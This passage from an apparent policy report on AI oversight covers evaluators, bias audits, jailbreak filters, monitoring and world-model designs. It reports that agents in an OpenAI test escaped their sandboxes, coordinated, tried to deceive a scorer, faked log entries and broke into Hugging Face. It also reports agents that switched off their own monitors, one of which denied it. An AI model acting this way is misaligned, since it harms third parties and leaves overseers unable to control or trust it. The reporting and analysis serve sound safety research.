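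There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. In Apollo's 2024 experiments, some models deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead the developers to remove their skills. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert misconduct, and the rate of such misconduct fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be facing a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misconduct. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

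METR has raised the same concern about Anthropic's models. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but warned that models' awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence from alignment tests, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

Rare misconduct is hard to rule out even when a model does not recognise that it is being tested. If the model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, agents performing a million similar tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times.

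Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by giving the model real software and internet access, but that also makes the tests more dangerous. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a test. In an AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to an account linked in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

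These problems make it hard to defend licensing the most capable models on test results alone. Tests are still good at warning of danger, and a developer that ignores a warning has little excuse. But to conclude that a model is safe, an assessor also needs to know how the company trained it, what happened in earlier incidents and how staff use it internally. Outsiders can learn most of this only from the company.

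### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR close to employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks.

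Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

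OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that examines the internal workings of models). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four assessors with different specialities may notice more than one would, unless their agreed scopes all exclude the same sensitive subject.

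These arrangements are voluntary, although both companies have also signed the White House Accord, which commits them to using outside auditors. The evaluators resemble bank examiners more in their access than in their authority, because an AI company can end that access or decline to renew it, while a bank cannot dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

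The objection about authority is correct. The objection about independence is less convincing, because METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the evidence did not support this conclusion, partly because of a small and badly framed staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared.

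### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

A more demanding test of the arrangement was METR's study, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI systems that build better successors could leave less time to notice and fix problems. METR spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who examined internal data and held about 15 interviews.

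METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A composite of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, and other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

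Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table describing the gaps, but readers still have to trust its judgement.

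According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a report on the dangers of faster AI research would do harm if competitors used it to accelerate theirs. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything embarrassing about its research, and the public cannot tell which reason is behind a redaction.

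METR only partly endorsed its host's position. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

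Anthropic's control over the investigation is more troubling than any sign of bias. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic could also decline requests for data. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for this study, although companies had given it access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

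Money was a smaller problem. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Needing that access can give an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism, even if the companies don't pay it.

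In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outside scientists need to see the evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and form their own views, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring that risk. She also argued that publication makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. METR's November study falls well short of this standard of transparency because of Anthropic's redactions.

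The study was still much better than nothing, since without it the public would have had only Anthropic's word. But it was an informed second opinion rather than an audit that others could verify. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. A less dramatic solution would be to give a regulator the legal right to see the unredacted version, so that it could check METR's reasoning without revealing the secrets to Anthropic's competitors.

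### Audits for bias

Auditing hiring or lending software is easier in one respect, because auditors can examine thousands of past decisions and the software is unlikely to behave differently during an audit. Free toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, measure differences in how a system treats groups of people and offer ways to reduce them.

One common measure is the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a system selects people from two groups. If the system recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

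The toolkits cannot determine which measure is fair. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply for a job have a required qualification, a program that selects exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but its impact ratio is 0.6. Raising the ratio to 1 would mean rejecting qualified men or accepting unqualified women. Software cannot settle a disagreement between an employer who says the program is accurate and a critic who asks whether the job really needs the qualification.

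Documentation helps buyers ask such questions. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, its limits and its performance for different groups. Many developers now publish them but often leave out the parts buyers most need. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers usually described the training but often omitted the limitations and evaluation results.

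New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish low ratios and keep using the tool, though older laws against discrimination still apply. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

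Compliance appears to be very low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

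The city did little to find out. It relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Few rejected applicants know that software assessed them, so few can complain. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

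The law was weak mainly because the city let companies decide whether they were covered, set small fines and waited for complaints. The technical part was a smaller problem, since calculating an impact ratio takes little more than arithmetic and good records. A law on frontier models could repeat all three mistakes, with much less reliable tests.

### Private regulators and the people who pay them

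Governments often lack the staff to audit complex technology. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods met it. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators, pay for its services and follow its rules. The government would check results and withdraw the licences of regulators that missed the target.

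Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better and cheaper methods of oversight. A private regulator could pay engineers more than a ministry can, and would have a commercial reason to replace useless forms with automatic checks. Their scheme would also adapt to new technology more easily than a detailed statute, because the government would fix the goal but let the methods change. It would give private regulators more power than the FRONTIER Act gives its licensed evaluators, who assess developers but do not write rules for them.

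Competition among regulators improves oversight only if the government can tell good regulators from lenient ones. It can count crashes for self-driving cars and compare selection rates for hiring software. No such record exists for catastrophic risks, so a regulator with useless methods might seem effective until the first disaster. Companies would also have an incentive to choose lenient regulators, the same incentive Charlie Bullock saw in Anthropic's draft bill.

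Governments could partly solve this by testing the regulators themselves. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An authority could run similar exercises and refuse licences to regulators that missed too many planted faults. The exercises would show how well regulators detect known kinds of problem and how much access they need.

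The risk that auditors will please their clients is well established. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution.

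An AI regulator could copy most of this by collecting fees from developers, assigning the evaluators itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of their staff have worked at AI companies or might want to. Developers would also lose the choice of evaluator that Hadfield and Clark count on to drive competition. That choice may be worth keeping for hiring software, where the government can measure results, but for catastrophic risks it mostly lets companies look for a lenient auditor.

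## Filters, monitoring and containment of deployed systems

When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's practice network, the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Customers get the model with the safeguards on, so how much it can help a criminal depends largely on how well those safeguards work.

### The layers around a running model

Developers first use reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but users can often get the model to comply anyway. Filters on prompts and answers are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse.

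Account checks apply to customers rather than single messages. A company can ask for proof of identity, close an account that keeps triggering the filters, or lift the filters for someone with a good reason. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) needed such an exemption because OpenAI's filters at first hindered its study of an attack by OpenAI's own agents.

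Agents need closer supervision because they take actions. A monitor, usually another model, reads an agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI built a monitor for long tasks that follows the whole run, because steps that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. It can pause the session until the user has checked it.

To limit the damage if an agent misbehaves, developers run it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with little or no access to other systems. Some sandboxes are much stronger than others. Ordinary containers share the core of the host machine's operating system, so an agent that breaks the core may reach the whole machine, according to the technology news site The Stack. A "microVM" gives each sandbox its own core.

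Developers can also mark generated text, images and video. The marks may help viewers spot a fake, but they don't stop anyone from making one.

### Training a filter, and what it costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what a filter should block and allow. Their example for chemical weapons allows questions about high-school chemistry but blocks questions about purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote both acceptable and prohibited requests and answers. The researchers had these translated, reworded and combined with known tricks for evading safeguards, then used the results to train one filter to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

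As the model writes, the second filter estimates after each word or piece of a word how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the constitution and generate fresh examples without retraining the main model.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, but it also refused far too many harmless requests.

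A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the filters. A model's own refusals may therefore achieve little against someone determined to get round them. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

That added computation was a serious obstacle, and a year later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) largely removed it. The final system first checks internal signals that the main model already computes as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, go to a separate filter that reads the prompt and answer together. The researchers compared this system with three earlier designs, counting a serious failure whenever an attack technique got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half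 the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter system | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, separate for prompts and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using signals inside the model | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

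The older filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, while the newest would add less than 1%. Cost would therefore be a weak reason for a company to leave the newest filters out.

The improvement in resistance to jailbreaks is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over 1,736 hours and found one serious failure. At the older filters' failure rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No technique got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

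Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals a day on a service with 100 million daily requests. If 100 of those requests are truly dangerous and the filter catches 95 of them, only about one refusal in 500 stops anything dangerous. Scientists probably receive a disproportionate share of the mistaken refusals, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal signals alone were more likely than a separate filter to flag harmless scientific requests. Account checks can reduce these mistakes by exempting people whose work the company has verified.

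### How long safeguards hold

The AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak. In late 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

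In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, said the team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack it already knew. A model released six months later took over seven hours, though Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credited the gains to companies' investment in safeguards.

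Companies have made that investment very unevenly. Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These priorities are sensible, but the impressive figures for weapons are weak evidence of protection from fraud or harassment.

More recent results don't suggest the problem is going away. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the previous year's seven hours, though the models and subjects may not be comparable.

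A filter that takes an expert six hours to bypass would stop most amateurs, but if one expert publishes a method, everyone else can use it until the company finds out and repairs the filter. The protection therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices. Thousands of attempts are fairly conspicuous, so account checks may catch an attacker who would eventually get past the filters.

### Why three filters are not a thousand times better than none

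Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third filters add nothing and 10% still get through.

Combining filters helps much less if even a few attacks fool all of them for the same reason. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks fool all three for a common reason, and their other mistakes are independent. Each filter then misses about 9.1% of the remaining attacks. Together they miss 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.07% of all attacks, which is more than ten times the 0.1% they would miss if all their mistakes were independent.

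Filters are likely to share blind spots when developers train them on the same examples. Attackers make this worse because, once they find the 1% of methods that work, they can use them every time instead of choosing at random. False alarms also add up, so three filters that each wrongly block 0.1% of requests can together wrongly block up to 0.3%.

Combining different kinds of filters helps. Cunningham and colleagues paired a standalone filter with one that reads the main model's internal signals, and found that the pair's mistakes were less correlated than those of two standalone filters. The mixed pair also stopped more attacks and used less computation. The failures of a filter and a sandbox should be even less correlated. But layers that look independent may rely on the same software, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

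### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Starting on 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes and intended them to have no access to the internet or to one another. But the sandboxes had one opening, a shared service called Artifactory that let agents download software packages and could reach the internet.

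Agents had been misusing this service for two months. In May, during training, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May others had used the service to get onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff traced an alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym test whose agents were leaving each other messages. The employees on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests, although the leaders of its security response did not understand that agents were communicating.

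METR reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. Late on 8 July, an agent decided its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents were posting within hours, and about 1,200 eventually joined. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they started looking for ways to deceive it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

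On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents discovered flaws in Hugging Face's systems, used them to obtain private data and then began running commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, and they copied four private code repositories. Most of the leading agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

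OpenAI still had not noticed the activity when some agents turned to its own research network and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate, and a day later they connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated days earlier.

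Impossible tasks help explain the agents' persistence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized", and a few refused to join. But of the 533 agents that METR tracked from before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

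Agents also learned to fake entries in the records of their own actions. METR found fakes in about 7% of the records, and all of them appeared to be small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than people. METR found altered results in the records that OpenAI gave it, but OpenAI, which also investigated, maintains that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. If agents can alter those logs, a monitor may miss the behaviour it is meant to catch.

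METR's conclusions warrant some caution. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had been involved in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing how well the company's safeguards worked.

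The evidence on that question therefore comes from OpenAI. The company ran these tests without its customer safeguards or its monitors. In later experiments, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alarm also might not have stopped the attack, since OpenAI's staff had already received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

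I think the incident counts more against OpenAI's use of safeguards than against safeguards in general. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet both depended on Artifactory, so they were closer to one layer than two. OpenAI has since removed the service from its research sandboxes, moved agents into microVMs and required monitoring of tests that give tools to its more capable models. When a severe alarm sounds, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

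OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release while it made some of these repairs, so at least in this case, better tooling involved a short halt. The attack happened during testing, before any release, so a company that protects only the version of a model its customers use leaves some of its most dangerous work unprotected. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns this kind of internal testing.

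### Agents that switched off their monitors

Monitoring has also had problems since then. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases from its internal programming work earlier that month. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Its instructions had told it not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra disabled its own monitor while copying code, and denied this when it reported to the programmer.

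OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off. It admits that it has not established whether the agents took their instructions too literally or tended to evade supervision. Taking instructions too literally would be less worrying, but the monitor would be off either way. The false denial is harder to explain as excessive obedience. Astra may still respect security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI reported, because serious cases can still occur at a lower rate of misconduct when a company runs very many agents.

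Companies can address part of this without understanding why it happens. An agent that edits code should not have permission to change the system that monitors it, and a separate program can block any agent whose monitor is missing. These are ordinary security practices, and it is worrying that a leading developer had not applied them everywhere. An outside review published in October also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

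Slow detection makes every other weakness worse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Monitoring that slow can help investigators reconstruct an incident but does little to contain it.

### Models that anyone can download

All these layers depend on the developer running the model. When someone else runs downloaded weights, only the refusals trained into the model remain. Davies's team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

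Users can also train the refusals away. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 doing this to Llama 2-Chat, a set of models whose weights Meta had published. Afterwards, the largest version refused about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. A developer that wants to publish weights safely has to make the model itself less dangerous, for example by leaving hazardous knowledge out of its training.

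Open weights also have security benefits. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a model on its own machines, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that this kept the credentials in the attackers' data within Hugging Face's environment. A small organisation under attack may not want to send such material to an AI company, or the company's filters may block it.

Open models limit what filters on closed ones can achieve. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents. If an open model reaches a dangerous ability a year after a closed one, even a perfect filter on the closed model delays wide access to that ability by only a year. That year may be valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare for epidemics. A pause on training could at least stop developers from making and publishing stronger open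 models.

### Marks on generated content

A mark can be a visible label, a signed record of origin attached to a file, or a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a watermark for text. Before the model chooses each word, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two and nudges the model towards one part. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

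A text watermark divides the vocabulary into two parts and nudges the model towards words from one of them. If each part would normally supply half the model's words, 200 words of unwatermarked text will contain about 100 from the favoured part, give or take 7. If the nudge raises the share to 70%, the count is 140, which would almost never happen by chance. Rewording the text weakens the signal, and a short message contains too few words for a reliable result. Images and video leave more room for a hidden pattern, but a screenshot can remove a record of origin attached to the file.

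The larger difficulty is getting people to use watermarks. A watermark identifies only content from tools that add one, and someone running an open-weight model can delete that step. Content without a watermark may therefore still be AI-generated. Even when content has a watermark, viewers won't know unless the platform checks for it and displays a label.

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 often did not voluntarily disclose their use of AI. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) cites a count of that spending by the journalism institute Poynter. Some advertisements used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the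 Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

Voluntary marking of AI-generated content works worst for deceptive content, which most needs it. A political campaign would lose little by admitting that it used AI to draw a cheerful crowd, but it would have strong reasons to hide that it used AI to invent a statement by an opponent. Law can help by placing the duty on platforms, which are fewer and easier to find than the people who make fakes. A California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to check content for standard records of its origin and show them to users from 2027. Platforms will still be able to show only the records that a tool attached and nobody has removed.

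## Designs that plan or predict within limits

Filters and monitors don't change the underlying model, so an attacker who gets past them can still use a fully capable model. Carvão hoped instead for new kinds of models with safeguards built into their core structure.

Well-known scientists back three proposals of this kind. Yann LeCun wants systems that plan their actions under fixed safety rules. Yoshua Bengio wants a system that only makes predictions, which could block the dangerous actions of other systems. A group led by the computer scientist David Dalrymple wants mathematical proof that an AI's actions stay within stated limits. All three proposals need a world model, a component that predicts the results of a given action.

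### LeCun's objective-driven AI

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) argued that this makes language models impossible to control. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time.

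The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Current models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they write very long proofs that pass computer verification. In *Debating Technology*, a World Economic Forum discussion at Davos in January 2025, LeCun claimed that language models are incapable of reasoning or complex planning, which also looks wrong now. But his safety argument can still hold, because a model may reason very well and have no identifiable component that contains its goals.

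LeCun's design has such a component. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would produce. A cost module scores those states, and an actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. That total combines a task cost, which measures how far the outcome is from the goal, with safety costs, which penalise dangerous states at any point in the sequence. LeCun calls the safety costs guardrails and wants them to be immutable, so that further training cannot weaken them.

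Suppose a robot has to carry hot soup to a table. The short route has a task cost of 2, but it passes close to a child, which adds a safety cost of 5. The long route has a task cost of 4 and no safety cost. The totals are 7 and 4, so the robot takes the long route. For bigger tasks, LeCun would stack several planners, with guardrails at every level. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top planner might output "go to the airport" and a lower one "hail a taxi".

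LeCun concludes that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction". VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes a similar claim, that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But a system that does exactly what its goals specify is safe only if someone specified them correctly.

### How the world model learns

LeCun's preferred world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder, which turns a video into a set of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which estimates the representation of a missing or future part. The encoder can keep the path of a moving car and leave out details nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A system trained to predict every pixel wastes computation on those details.

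During training, the encoder could make the predictor always right by giving every video the same representation, but the model would then be useless. Developers can prevent this by penalising representations that vary too little from one video to the next, or by taking the correct answers from a separate copy of the encoder that changes slowly.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They set a task by showing the system a picture of the desired result. The system tried 800 possible movements in its world model, compared each predicted result with the picture, and repeated this ten times with movements closer to the best ones. The robot then made one movement, looked again and replanned.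 Choosing a movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video.

The robot could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, but the researchers had to give it pictures of two intermediate steps. Without these pictures, a planner that minimises the distance to the goal gets stuck, because the robot may first have to move away from a cup's destination to pick the cup up. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) largely solved this problem by adding a second planner that chooses the intermediate steps.

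| Planner | Pictures supplied | Cup placed | Box placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, one level | Two intermediate steps and the result | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2, one level | The result only | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, two levels | The result only | 70% | 60% |

This is progress in robotics, but it provides little evidence about safety, because these planners minimised only the distance to a goal and had none of the guardrails LeCun describes. They are also very different from the language-model agents that can break into a company's network.

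Investors are nevertheless funding the idea. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his company AMI, and *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, it helps the case that JEPAs could be capable with little training compute, which would also make them harder to regulate with a compute threshold.

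### Who writes the safety terms

An engineer can write a reasonable safety penalty for a robot arm in an afternoon, for example one that applies to any movement within half a metre of a person. It is much harder to write one for an assistant that gives advice, runs a business or does scientific research, because no formula for "harm" covers everything such an assistant might do.

Steven Byrnes, who researches this problem full-time, makes it his main objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's 2022 paper, which sets out the design, suggests that the fixed costs might include counterparts of hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as social drives such as taking pleasure in the joy of people nearby. Byrnes argues that the first three would work against human control. For instance, an AI that minimises "hunger" has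 a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it.

The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes tries to fill in the details by imagining that developers pay people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, train a network to reproduce the ratings, and freeze that network inside the cost module. An AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes does not predict this particular outcome, but he argues that a planner searching for the best score will tend to find situations that the network rates wrongly, and the frozen network would keep making those mistakes.

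LeCun argues that developers will solve alignment through trial and error in closed-off test systems. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for powerful entities, a practice he says is "called law making".

The comparison with law is weaker than he suggests. Legislators rely on courts to interpret vague wording and on most people roughly understanding what a law is for, while a planner minimises the cost function exactly as written. Companies also exploit ambiguous rules, as the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework suggests. Trial and error works better for a warehouse robot, whose mistakes developers can see and correct, but it is a poor answer for a system that can escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

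Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, accepts that the problem is serious and proposes changes to the architecture. It adds that looking for flaws in such designs is good practice for researchers who may soon have to judge alignment proposals written by AI.

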